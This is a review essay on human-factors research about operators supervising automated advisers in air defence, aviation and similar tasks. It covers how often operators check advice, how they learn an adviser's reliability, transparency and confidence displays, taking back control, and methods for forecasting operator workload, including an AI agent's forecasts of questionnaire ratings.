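People differ in how willing they are to keep checking. Merritt and colleagues surveyed 475 people online about their attitudes to automation and how often they would monitor it in hypothetical high-workload situations. Respondents who attached more importance to monitoring said they would do it more often, with a correlation of 0.42, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Favouring automation as a way to ease a heavy workload did not significantly predict how often they said they would monitor. Nobody in the survey had to monitor anything, so the results are better evidence of intentions than of behaviour on a busy watch.

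Multitasking ability may matter too. *How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026) investigates whether better multitaskers experience different benefits and drawbacks when supervising imperfect automation in simulated air traffic control. Checking the AI takes less away from other work for people who switch between tasks easily, so more checks are worth making for them. But an employer who selected operators only for their total output could end up with people who are good at the manual tasks and neglect the AI.

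An employer also cannot tell who will rely on automation just by asking who trusts it. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 active-duty military aviators on a version of the same task battery with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust automation nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it. When their workload was higher, they were more likely to follow a prompt to switch the automation on.

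With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust, and switching automation on is different from accepting a label for a radar contact. Still, the finding suggests that the lower trust ratings in Sato and colleagues' experiment may not mean that busy operators will rely on the AI less. A busy operator may trust the AI less but follow it more because there isn't time to do the work by hand. Among the aviators, more use of the automation was associated with better task scores but not with lower perceived workload.

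### How operators learn the AI's reliability

To decide whether the AI's advice is worth checking, an operator needs some idea of how often it is wrong. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, examined how people form this estimate, using data from three earlier experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. After exclusions, the data covered 240 students who classified vessels on a map of the sea with help from an automated adviser. For each vessel, the student chose a classification, saw the adviser's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. The student then learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the adviser's next recommendation would be correct.

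The adviser's reliability changed during most versions of the experiment, and nobody told the students when. In one version it fell from 90% to 30% for 40 vessels and then recovered. On average, the students' estimates of reliability moved towards the true value, but they lagged behind and never fully reached it. The adviser's latest result had a large effect on the next estimate, so a few correct answers in a row could restore confidence too quickly.

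One simple model of this kind of learning, the delta rule, corrects the estimate a little after each result:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

Under one learning rule, an operator updates their estimate of the adviser's reliability after each result, moving it a fixed fraction of the way toward 1 if the adviser was right or toward 0 if it was wrong. This fraction is the learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, an operator who thinks the adviser is 90% reliable lowers the estimate to 81% after seeing one mistake. Strickland and colleagues compared this rule with several alternatives, including one in which people keep their estimate until the evidence against it is strong enough and then change it abruptly.

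In all these models, learning depends on seeing results. The students saw a result every time, but an operator who accepts advice without checking may never find out whether it was right. Suppose a new kind of jamming cuts an adviser's reliability from 90% to 50%. Under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, the average estimate falls below 60% after 14 results. At 40 recommendations an hour, an operator who checks every one reaches that point in 21 minutes. An operator who checks one in four takes 84 minutes, and by then has accepted 42 recommendations unchecked, about half of them wrong.

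Counting advice as right whenever nothing obviously went wrong would be worse. An operator who checked a quarter of the recommendations and assumed the rest were correct would come to estimate that the adviser was right 87.5% of the time, even if it was right only half the time. This estimate would make further checks look even less worthwhile. Some checks are therefore worth making even when the earlier formula implies they are not, because they keep the estimate up to date as well as catching errors.

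Experiments have tested parts of this explanation separately. Sato and colleagues showed that people look at the automated task less when other work is harder. Strickland and colleagues found that estimates lag even in a study that gave complete feedback and described no competing task. It is still a conjecture that busy operators stop updating their estimates because they see fewer results. The trust ratings support it only partly, since trust held steady in one of Sato and colleagues' groups but fell in the other with no change in the alarm. Researchers could test the conjecture by lowering an adviser's reliability partway through a session, giving feedback only on the advice that participants checked, and comparing people with and without other work.

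Errors that are hard to see probably slow learning further. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how experience with a decision aid and the visibility of its errors affect how well people judge it. In air defence, a false warning about an airliner may become obvious once the aircraft answers a radio call. But if the AI labels a hostile aircraft harmless and the aircraft flies past without attacking, the operator may never learn that the label was wrong.

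### Students and rare failures

Most of these experiments used students who had just learned the task, and professionals could do better or worse. An experienced operator may recognise an implausible label at a glance, which makes checking easier and more effective. But the same operator may have seen the system work for years and hardly expect an error. Merritt and colleagues cite evidence of complacency in both experts and novices, so experience evidently does not always prevent it. Students also lose nothing when a simulated engine fails, so their results cannot show how much more often people would check if failures had real consequences.

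The failures in these experiments were also frequent. False warnings in Sato and colleagues' study came every 100 seconds on average and made up 30% of all warnings. That share is close to the one in the earlier hypothetical watch, where a third of the warnings were false. The results therefore apply better to false warnings than to missed attackers, which the study did not simulate.

Rare errors are difficult to study in a laboratory. If an adviser makes one error in 1,000 recommendations and gives 40 an hour, an operator will see an error about once every 25 hours, and about 92% of participants in a two-hour session would see none. Researchers therefore raise the error rate, but participants who see an error every few minutes have more reason to check than an operator who has not seen one for weeks. Gouraud and colleagues cite a laboratory task without automation in which people were less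 likely to detect signals when they were rarer. Experiments with frequent errors probably overstate how well operators catch rare ones.

Experimenters can instead let the automation fail only once per participant. This design needs many participants because each one either catches the failure or misses it, and after the first failure they know to expect another. Even if the failure comes near the end, a short session cannot reproduce the experience of years of reliable service.

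How well an operator catches a failure also depends on what they can check the AI against. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability* (2025) examines failure detection in simulated air traffic control with higher-degree automation, which goes further towards making the decision, and lower-degree automation, which mainly organises the information. Having both could help when only the higher-degree automation failed, but it could do harm when both failed. An operator who checks a wrong label against a display containing the same mistake will not find a discrepancy.

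## Judging the advice and taking the task back

An operator who suspects that a piece of advice is wrong still has to check it and act on the result. Suppose the AI labels as hostile an aircraft that is climbing steadily along an airline route. The table lists the operator's steps, with hypothetical times. Without a radio call, the first three steps take 45 seconds, the time per check used in the earlier arithmetic.

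| Step | Time | What the operator must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence on speed, height, heading and identity | 20 s from the screen, up to 5 min by radio | Where to look, and which evidence does not come from the AI |
| Compare the evidence with the label | 15 s | How airliners and attackers usually fly, and what the AI bases its labels on |
| Accept or reject the label | 10 s, plus the time to warn anyone who has acted on it | How often the AI is wrong, and how bad each mistake would be |
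| Classify aircraft by hand if the AI has failed | Several minutes if many are waiting | How to do the task, and what else is in the air |

Waiting for more evidence can improve both the advice and the operator's check of it. In the task described in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants moved step by step and tried to identify a hostile ship from its movements. A decision aid highlighted the most likely threat, but only from the sixth move, because it needed several moves of data to be useful. It became more accurate with each further move, so an operator using an aid like this has to choose between acting early and waiting for better advice.

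Reading advice also takes time, even when the advice is worthless. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, asked 36 students to decide whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse. One aid was right 82% of the time and another 50%, no better than chance. Students responded more slowly with the 50% aid than with no aid, and the better aid did not make them significantly faster. With either aid, wrong suggestions slowed them more than right ones. These decisions took under two seconds, so the experiment doesn't show how long a radar operator would hesitate, but a label that contradicts the other evidence would probably slow the operator too.

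Operators can learn some of what they need before the watch, when learning it doesn't delay anything. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025, *Transparent systems, opaque results*) had people avoid collisions at sea in a simulation, with an aid that made recommendations. Participants followed the recommendations more often and performed better when the instructions explained which features of the situation the aid used.

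### Choosing between two vehicles

In a long series of experiments, psychologists at the University of Western Australia have studied how people judge advice. On each mission, the participant chooses which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to a search area. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, how easily others could discover it and fuel use, and lower scores are better. The weights of the three scores vary. If they are 80%, 10% and 10%, the participant can look at only one score, but if they are 45%, 45% and 10%, the participant must consider two. Rain, traffic and other factors on a vehicle's route also change its scores.

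An automated adviser called the Recommender makes the same calculation and recommends a vehicle, but it sometimes misses a factor or adds the wrong amount for one. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students used a version that was right 75% of the time, so each received 50 wrong recommendations over 200 missions. They had 25 seconds to accept its choice or pick the other vehicle, and then learned the right answer. The researchers wanted an aid reliable enough for people to use, which earlier work had put at about 70%, but with enough errors to analyse.

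The researchers varied the system's transparency, meaning how much of its reasons, inputs and expected results it shows. With low transparency, students saw only how heavily the Recommender weighted each score. With high transparency, they also saw bar charts of the scores it had calculated. The charts had a symbol for each factor the Recommender had included and showed how much that factor added or subtracted. A student could catch a missed factor by noticing a symbol on the map that was not on the chart.

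| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 86% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

These rates mean that, with low transparency, students chose the right vehicle on about 82.5% of missions. They had done as well in practice without the Recommender (83%), although they were two or three seconds faster with it. High transparency raised the figure to about 86.5%, nearly all because students accepted correct advice more often. They still followed 27% of the wrong recommendations, even though the screen showed evidence of the mistake. This is disappointing because human oversight exists largely to catch such mistakes.

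Other experiments in the series found the same thing. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared Recommenders that were 65% and 90% reliable. People using the less reliable one tended to reject good advice, and a fuller display corrected this. People using the more reliable one tended to accept bad advice, and the fuller display did not help, perhaps because they had stopped looking at it closely.

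In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled six of their experiments. On average, high transparency made people faster and more accurate and lowered their workload, but it did not make them significantly better at rejecting wrong advice. It also made them more inclined to agree with the Recommender. The evidence comes from one research group and one kind of task, but the pattern is consistent.

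### Showing how confident the AI is

In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the students also saw a confidence label with each recommendation. "Highly confident" advice was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" advice 60%, and the researchers told the students these percentages in training. The students paid attention to the labels, but overall they were no more accurate and no faster than students without them, and their workload was no lower.

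| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 87% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 74% | 64% |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Share of all missions decided correctly | 82% | 88% |
| Share correct if they had always accepted | 60% | 90% |

The last two rows, derived from the others, show where the students' effort was useful. By judging the somewhat confident advice, they got 22 more missions right in every 100 than if they had accepted all of it. With the highly confident advice, they spent about ten seconds on each mission and did slightly worse than if they had accepted everything. A busy operator with these confidence labels could accept the highly confident advice at once and spend the time saved on the rest.

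This would be a bad rule if some mistakes were much worse than others, as they are in air defence. It also depends on the confidence labels being accurate. Tatasciore and colleagues warn that confidence information can mislead when the automation lacks some relevant information. For example, an AI could give wrong advice with a high confidence label when it encounters a new kind of jamming.

Operators also need to know how often advice with each confidence label is right. The same paper describes an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots used an aid to deal with ice on their aircraft. When the aid reported low confidence, it was right only 25% of the time, and pilots commonly responded by always disagreeing with it. That was a good strategy with their aid but would have been a poor one with the Recommender, whose less confident advice was right more often than not.

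The researchers had expected a "somewhat confident" label to make students study the fuller display when they needed it, but they found no sign of this. High transparency helped about equally with and without the labels.

### Why more information does not always slow decisions

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), students made correct decisions faster with a full display than with a medium one, even though the full display contained more to read. Each of the 142 students used one of three displays. The first gave no extra information, the medium display showed the scores that the system had calculated, and the full display also showed how it had calculated them. Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds with no extra information, 19.9 seconds with the medium display and 15.7 seconds with the full one.

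Suppose a vehicle needs 30 minutes to reach the search area and a storm adds 14, but the system adds only 10. The medium display shows a total of 40. To check it, the student has to find the original 30 and the storm on the map, add 14 and notice that the total should be 44. The full display shows "+10" beside a storm symbol, and the student only has to compare that with the "+14" on the map. The researchers similarly attribute the faster decisions to simple graphical symbols that people could process efficiently.

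The group with no extra information was still the fastest. But the other two groups also had to report after each mission whether the system's information had been accurate. They probably spent some of their extra time checking it, which the first group had no reason to do.

A fuller display can also save time in a less welcome way, by making people check the advice less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) measured how often people verified the advice as well as how quickly they decided. More transparency led to less verification and no gain in accuracy. Decision times alone can't show whether people are checking more efficiently or checking less because a detailed chart has reassured them. Eye tracking, which Gegoff and colleagues propose for future work, could help distinguish the two.

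Some propose showing the information without a recommendation, so that people have to think for themselves. Gegoff and colleagues also tested this and found that, in their task, it did more harm than good. Without recommendations, students were slightly better at judging whether the system's information was accurate (94% against 93%), but they chose the right vehicle less often (85% against 89%) and took 1.3 seconds longer.

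### Whether this holds with other duties running

In most of these experiments, participants' only task was to judge the Recommender's advice. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft came closer to the conditions of a busy watch by cutting the time for each decision from 25 seconds to 12. With less time, participants were less accurate and reported a higher workload. High transparency improved their accuracy but did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

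An earlier experiment by the same group added other tasks that participants had to do by hand. According to the group's later papers, high transparency again failed to offset the effects of the extra work, and it did not change decision time or workload. The one second that students saved in the 2024 experiment may therefore disappear when an operator has other duties. I still expect a good display to help a busy operator judge advice, but not to make up for the lack of time.

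Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators on all four tasks of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery at once. Software could take over any task. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the aviators' estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act. The researchers conclude that this panel increased workload and recommend leaving it off by default.

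Their averages are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The aviators rated their workload almost the same with the panel (61.0 out of 100) as without it (61.4), and by the report's scoring rule they multitasked more efficiently with it. The panel also explained when the software would take over a task, rather than why a recommendation was right. This experiment is therefore weak evidence that explaining advice adds to workload, although an extra panel does give a busy operator one more thing to look at.

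### When the automation fails to act

Sometimes the automation misses something and gives no advice, so the operator has to do the task by hand. Researchers call this return to manual. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, using simulated air traffic control with 204 students. The students had to accept aircraft entering their sector, hand off those leaving, and prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft would pass too close to each other.

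Half of the students had a lower degree of automation, which highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. These students had to work out which pairs would conflict and then intervene. The other half had a higher degree of automation, which resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts over three half-hour sessions.

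Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer than those with the lower degree to resolve conflicts the automation missed. At 510 knots, an aircraft covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the 5-mile minimum separation. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved. Students with the lower degree were probably faster because they had to keep judging pairs of aircraft anyway, so they were already following the traffic. They also raised more false alarms.

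An AI adviser resembles the lower version because the operator still makes each decision. The result therefore supports using advisers rather than systems that act by themselves, at least where quick recovery matters more than routine workload. But an operator who accepts every recommendation without checking it may lose this advantage.

Every three minutes, the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement with the task from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the last two ratings before each failure and tested whether these averages predicted how well the student would handle the failure. The table covers both versions of the automation. Its last column shows what each effect would mean for a student who normally resolves 80% of missed conflicts.

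| Rating one point above the student's own average | Odds of resolving a missed conflict | Example, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Divided by 1.75 | 70% |
| Fatigue | Divided by 1.40 | 74% |
| Trust | Multiplied by 1.36 | 84% |
| Engagement | No significant effect | 80% |

When the researchers analysed both groups together, none of the four ratings predicted how quickly students resolved the conflicts. Students who reported more workload also tended to report more fatigue, so the effects in the table overlap, and adding them up would exaggerate the decline. The researchers did not set the workload, so a period of heavy traffic could have both raised a student's rating and made the next conflict harder to see.

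The effect of trust may seem surprising, because missed failures are often blamed on too much trust in automation. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may rise as people learn to predict what the automation will do, including when it will fail. However, their earlier experiment with the higher degree of automation found that rising trust made people slower to take over, rising fatigue made some of them faster, and workload predicted nothing. None of these results recurred in the new study.

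It would therefore be premature to let software shift tasks between person and machine based on such ratings. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* makes the wider point that a credible measurement of an operator's state is not enough by itself to predict harm or justify intervention.

Real operators may find taking over harder than these students did. The students had just practised the task by hand for half an hour, and they dealt with one missed conflict at a time. If the AI stops altogether, an operator who has not classified radar contacts by hand for months has to remember how to do the task and work out the current situation while contacts keep arriving. This extra work comes when the operator's other duties are likely to be urgent.

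### Letting operators choose when to use an aid

Operators have information that the software lacks, such as how tired they are or that a radio call is about to become complicated. This is a good reason to let them decide when to use an aid, but people do not always choose well. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, tried to teach better choices through practice. Their participants collected evidence about ship movements with help from a machine-learning aid. At first they had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid heavily, but later they could choose how much to collect and when to use the aid.

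When participants could choose, they collected less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required, but they still did better than on trials without the aid. The researchers see this as promising for short, hands-on training. But some of the improvement could have come from the aid itself, so it would be more useful to compare them with people who have the same aid but not the training. Collecting less evidence is not necessarily a failure, because an operator with other duties may have good reason to stop earlier.

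The Australian group, Tatasciore and colleagues, tested a smaller choice. In two experiments with 161 students in total, participants chose for each mission whether to see the fuller explanation of a recommendation (high transparency). They chose it on 41% of missions on average, although it appeared without delay and caused little clutter. Thirty-three students never chose it and 16 always did. Having the choice made them no more accurate than always having high transparency or always having low transparency. They reported more workload with the choice in one experiment, but not in the other, which measured workload after every mission.

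In the first of these experiments, students chose the fuller display for missions they had rated as harder. They chose it on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, which was not a significant difference, even though a mistake on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus. The stakes should have mattered too under the earlier rule for when a check is worth making. The bonus was at most 30 Australian dollars, and people might respond more to more serious consequences.

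*To Use or Not to Use* describes an online experiment in which 508 people decided when to use a generative AI tool that varied in speed and error rate. Compared with the best strategy, they sometimes gave up on useful AI too early and sometimes waited for it too long. A general instruction to use the AI more, or less, would correct one of these mistakes and make the other worse.

The results are more favourable when the operator decides whether to hand over a whole task. In half of Vogl and colleagues' sessions, the software suggested a handover by turning a switch red, and the aviator decided. In the other half, the software took over tasks and returned them automatically. The aviators scored about 84% on questions testing their understanding of the situation when they made the decision, against 64% when the software did. However, one sample question was which tasks had recently been automated,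 which is easier to answer for someone who flipped the switch, so the gap probably overstates the difference in how well they understood everything else.

The aviators also spent less time watching the automated fuel task when they had handed it over themselves. The researchers interpret this as better-judged trust. It could also be complacency, since the automation was designed to score only about 80% on that task.

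Handing over more work does not guarantee a lighter workload. In *Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation* (Brown, Folger and colleagues, 2021), 20 US military officers fought simulated forest fires with what appeared to be an automated agent but was really a person following a script. As the agent became more capable, the officers could put several tasks into one message, and they handed over more tasks in about the same number of messages. Their reported workload did not change. The scenarios became harder as the agent improved, so the added difficulty may have offset any reduction in workload.

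On this evidence, operators should usually decide when to hand over a task, because deciding seems to help them keep track of who is doing what. The case for letting them decide during a rush how closely to check the AI is weaker, because the students' choices depended on difficulty and hardly at all on the stakes. Before the watch begins, a commander could require checks on the most dangerous kinds of advice and leave the rest to the operator. Relying on consent for handovers also has a limit, because an operator overloaded enough to need help may not notice the red switch. Vogl and colleagues cite Casner and Schooler's argument that a forced handover can then be a vital safety net.

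## Predicting workload

An operator may be too busy to hand over work once a rush has started, so the rush has to be predicted. The prediction can come from the operator, from a simulation that designers run before the mission, or from software that estimates workload while the operator works.

| Source of the forecast | What goes in | What comes out | How far ahead | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
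| The operator | Experience of each task | A guess at how much performance will suffer | Minutes to weeks | People don't know their own susceptibility |
| A task-network model | A list of tasks with their timing and demands | A curve of workload over the mission | Before the mission | The demands are judgements, and handovers cost more than simple models assume |
| An AI agent that tries the task | Instructions and screens | Forecast questionnaire ratings | Before anyone does the task | The agent misjudges which difficulties bother people |
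| A live estimate | Recent events and actions, or body signals | An estimate of spare capacity | A few seconds | The warning is short, and complete lapses are hard to predict |

### The operator's own forecast

Operators forecast their workload informally whenever they agree to take on another duty. Finley, Benjamin and McCarley (2014), in *Metacognition of multitasking*, tested how good such forecasts are. Participants practised a tracking task, in which they had to stay on a target, and a memory task, in which they compared each new item with one from one, two or three items earlier. They then predicted how well they would track while doing both tasks, and did both. These are the averages for the 69 people in the first experiment:

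| | One item back | Two items back | Three items back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time on target | 49.9% | 41.9% | 33.5% |
| Actual time on target | 57.8% | 55.5% | 54.6% |
| Predicted loss since the last practice block | 10.8 points | 18.8 points | 27.2 points |
| Actual loss since the last practice block | 2.9 points | 5.2 points | 6.1 points |

People correctly expected a harder memory task to reduce their tracking performance more, but they expected about four times the loss that occurred. A second experiment with 48 people gave almost the same averages. The participants did slightly better on the memory task than they had in practice, so they did not keep up their tracking by neglecting the memory task.

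The individual forecasts were much less informative, as the correlation between each person's predicted and actual loss was close to zero. If a commander asks who can check the AI and answer the radio at the same time, the confident volunteers may be no better at it than the others. The commander would learn more by trying each person on both tasks together.

Measurement error may explain some of the missing correlation, because the actual losses were small and a short test measures small differences between people imprecisely. These two tasks also interfered with each other very little, so people might judge their own losses better when the losses are large enough to notice.

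People can also fail to adjust their forecasts once they are busy. In *Can you accurately monitor your behaviors while multitasking?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2023), 115 people saw 36 pairs of words for two seconds each. After each pair, they rated how likely they were to remember it. Some also had to identify the pitch of one or two sounds while the words were on the screen.

People who only studied word pairs predicted that they would remember 48% of them on average, but remembered 30%. Those who also had to identify two sounds predicted 47% but remembered only 17%, and were worse at predicting which pairs they would remember. In a second experiment, 77 students studied similar pairs, and half also had to click a messaging app's icon when they heard its notification. This half overestimated their memory by 30 percentage points, compared with 19 for the others. An operator who looks over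 several contacts during a radio call could likewise be too confident of remembering them afterwards.

Other evidence on this effect is mixed. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment by Peng and Tullis in which a similar sound task did not make people's forecasts less accurate, and suggest that the task was too easy to interfere. This can't be the whole explanation, because in Guo and colleagues' own experiment one sound led to as much overestimation as two. In *Multitasking costs on metacognition in a triple-task paradigm*, Konishi and colleagues had people do three tasks separately or together and rate their own performance about every 15 seconds. The ratings were least accurate when people did all three at once, although the same researchers had found no such loss with two tasks.

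A driving study by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues also describe, is closer to an operator's job. People who talked on a hands-free phone in a driving simulator made more serious errors than people who only drove, but they did not recall making more.

Differences in how researchers asked the question may explain part of the disagreement. Finley's participants made their forecasts before they started and compared several levels of difficulty, which made the burden of multitasking hard to overlook. Each of Guo's participants experienced only one condition and had to judge it while busy. An operator's forecast is therefore probably more useful before the watch than during a rush.

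People also tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. In a 1994 study, Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to need 34 days on average and took 56. A thesis is a poor guide to a 45-second check, but small errors add up when an operator makes 40 checks an hour. In the earlier example, an operator who expected each check to take 30 seconds would forecast a utilisation of 67% when the true figure was 83%.

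### Simulating the job before the mission

Designers can simulate an operator's tasks to forecast workload before a system exists. The US Army does this with the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool (IMPRINT), which represents a mission as a network of tasks, with rules for what starts each task and how long it lasts. Rowan's 2023 Naval Postgraduate School dissertation, *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, explains how to build such a model and tests its predictions.

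The modeller breaks the job into tasks and scores each one's demands on vision, hearing, thought, hand movement and so on. On the scale for thought, an automatic response scores 1.0, a judgement about one aspect of a situation 4.6, and a judgement about several aspects 6.8. Checking an AI's label against a contact's speed, height and heading would probably score 6.8, and the modeller would add a score for reading the screen. A simulation of the mission then adds up the scores of all tasks in progress at each moment.

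Rowan modelled the Multi-Attribute Task Battery and gave tracking a total score of 10.0, watching the gauges 8.4 and answering a radio call 10.5. Suppose an operator tracks for a full minute, watches the gauges from the 20th to the 40th second, and deals with a call from the 30th to the 45th. In the simplest version of the calculation, the workload curve looks like this:

| Seconds | Tasks in progress | Workload |
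|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | Tracking | 10.0 |
| 20–30 | Tracking, gauges | 18.4 |
| 30–40 | Tracking, gauges, radio call | 28.9 |
| 40–45 | Tracking, radio call | 20.5 |
| 45–60 | Tracking | 10.0 |

The average workload over the minute is 15.4, but the peak is almost twice as high. The operator is more likely to miss an error by the AI during the peak, so a planner needs the whole workload curve. IMPRINT can also account for tasks that compete for the same sense, such as two visual tasks.

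The scores are matters of judgement, so the forecast depends on who assigns them. Rowan first chose scores by matching each task to IMPRINT's descriptions, then asked three experts, who had 20 to 100 hours of practice on a version of the simulator, for their own scores. The experts gave the radio call an average of 16.9, compared with Rowan's 10.5. Average predicted workload was 7% higher in a hard condition than in an easy one with Rowan's scores, and 21% higher with the experts' scores.

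Forty people, mostly military officers, then completed both conditions. As the models predicted, participants rated their workload higher during the hard condition, their heartbeats were more even and their left pupils were slightly wider. Blood oxygen in the front of the brain did not differ between conditions. The NASA-TLX questionnaire showed no difference either, but participants filled it in only once, after both conditions, so it could hardly have detected one.

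Participants' pupils also widened in the five seconds after a radio call began, when the models predicted a spike in workload. However, their pupils widened about as much after calls to other aircraft, which needed no reply and had much lower predicted workload. An operator apparently has to work to find out that a call is for someone else. On a busy radio circuit, a planner who counted only the calls that needed an answer would therefore underestimate the load.

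### Workload after a handover

Rowan ran three experiments with 120 participants in total and found that workload stayed raised after a task passed between manual and automatic control. Simple models leave this out because they subtract a task's score as soon as the software takes over and add it back when the person resumes. But the operator may still be confirming that the software has control, or working out what has changed since it took over.

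Suppose software takes over a task with a workload score of 8.4 for 30 seconds. A simple model predicts a reduction of 252 units (8.4 × 30). If the handover and the return each add 4.2 to the operator's workload for 20 seconds, they add back 168 units, or two thirds of the reduction. If the software keeps the task for five minutes, the same 168 units offset less than 7% of the reduction. The size and length of the extra load are hypothetical, but the calculation shows why frequent short handovers may help an operator much less than a simple model predicts.

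### Asking an AI agent to try the task

A task-network model needs someone to score every task. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether an AI agent could forecast people's NASA-TLX ratings instead.

Three experiments involved 162 people, 54 in each. In the first, participants drafted an email using details from an attachment. In the second, they bought specified items from a website. In the third, they solved a mystery by asking a chatbot for files of clues. Everyone did a basic version of their task, a more complex version and a version with unhelpful presentation, such as a chatbot that kept repeating itself.

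An agent running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro forecast the ratings for the same versions. The researchers told it to judge either as an AI or as if it were a human, and had it either only read the materials or do the task first. In all three experiments, its forecasts matched people's ratings best when it judged as if it were a human and did the task first.

The highest correlation with people's ratings was 0.834, in the chatbot experiment. This is a strong result, but it doesn't mean that the agent can reliably rank designs. The researchers calculated it from average ratings on each of the questionnaire's six scales, so an agent could do well partly by knowing that computer work is more demanding mentally than physically. The total ratings, out of a possible 600, show where the best-performing agent went wrong:

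| | Basic | More complex | Unhelpful presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email: people | 288 | 318 | 308 |
| Email: agent | 57 | 92 | 112 |
| Website: people | 122 | 158 | 201 |
| Website: agent | 119 | 185 | 150 |
| Chatbot: people | 277 | 345 | 314 |
| Chatbot: agent | 102 | 138 | 133 |

In every experiment, the agent correctly predicted that both altered versions would be harder than the basic one. But its workload totals for the email and chatbot tasks were less than half of people's. For the website, it also picked the wrong version as the hardest. People had the most trouble with the unhelpful presentation, in which item names appeared only when they moved the mouse over a picture. The agent did not mention this problem when explaining its ratings.

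The agent also reversed the order of the two harder email versions, as did Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 when the researchers repeated that experiment. This mistake is less serious because people rated the two versions similarly, and 16 of the 54 participants agreed with the agent's order.

Kuo and colleagues show that a simple formula, fitted to people's ratings, brings the agent's totals closer to the human scale. Someone has to collect those ratings first, and if the agent ranks two versions of the same task in the wrong order, the formula can't correct it. The researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same ratings, so it may work less well on a new task.

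They recommend using the agent to compare a changed design with the original, and being cautious about using it to compare two different changes. The designer of an AI adviser could use the agent to predict whether adding an explanation panel would increase the operator's workload, but should test two competing panels on people. Even predicting the effect of one panel would go beyond the evidence, because the participants did one task at a time and an operator's overload comes largely from overlapping tasks.

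### Estimating workload from second to second

Nobody knows before a mission exactly when the contacts will arrive. Boehm, Matzke and colleagues tested whether software could predict workload a few seconds ahead from events on the operator's screen (*Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, 2021).

The 46 participants had to keep three, five or seven simulated drones flying. A full tank lasted 20 seconds, and participants could refuel a drone only when less than a quarter of its fuel was left, so they had five seconds to do it. They had to find a drone and hold the mouse over it to see its fuel level. A drone exploded if they didn't refuel it in time.

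The researchers measured workload with a detection response task. A small motor on the participant's shoulder vibrated every three to five seconds, and the participant pressed a pedal in response. People responded more slowly and missed more vibrations when they had more drones to manage.

The researchers then tried to predict these responses from what had just happened. They built statistical models using some of the participants and tested them on the others, so that a successful model would also work for a new operator. Individual events, such as a refuelling or an explosion in the last few seconds, predicted response times only weakly. Measures of how well participants were keeping track of the fuel did better:

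- the fuel left in the whole fleet, giving most weight to the emptiest drones
- the number of checks on drones with low fuel in the last three seconds
- the number of attempts to refuel a drone too early in the last three seconds

The fleet's weighted fuel was the average of the fourth roots of the drones' fuel levels, raised to the fourth power. Two drones at 50% give a value of 50. One drone at 10% and one at 90% have the same ordinary average but a weighted value of about 35, reflecting that one drone needs attention soon.

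A typical fall in weighted fuel, or a typical rise in either of the other two measures, slowed participants' responses about as much as adding two drones. Workload can therefore change substantially within seconds.

The models were worse at predicting missed vibrations. None of the fuel measures improved the predictions, and the best models used only the number of drones and how long the session had lasted. This is a serious weakness, because an operator who stops responding altogether may need help most. For this analysis, the researchers excluded the people who had missed the most vibrations, seven on the first day and five on the second. Some of them may have been the most overloaded, although others may simply have ignored the vibrations.

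The fuel measures predicted explosions in the next five seconds much better than individual events did. Boehm and colleagues treat an explosion as a sign of overload, but drones explode because they run out of fuel, so low fuel would predict explosions even if workload had no effect on them. The slower responses are therefore better evidence of workload.

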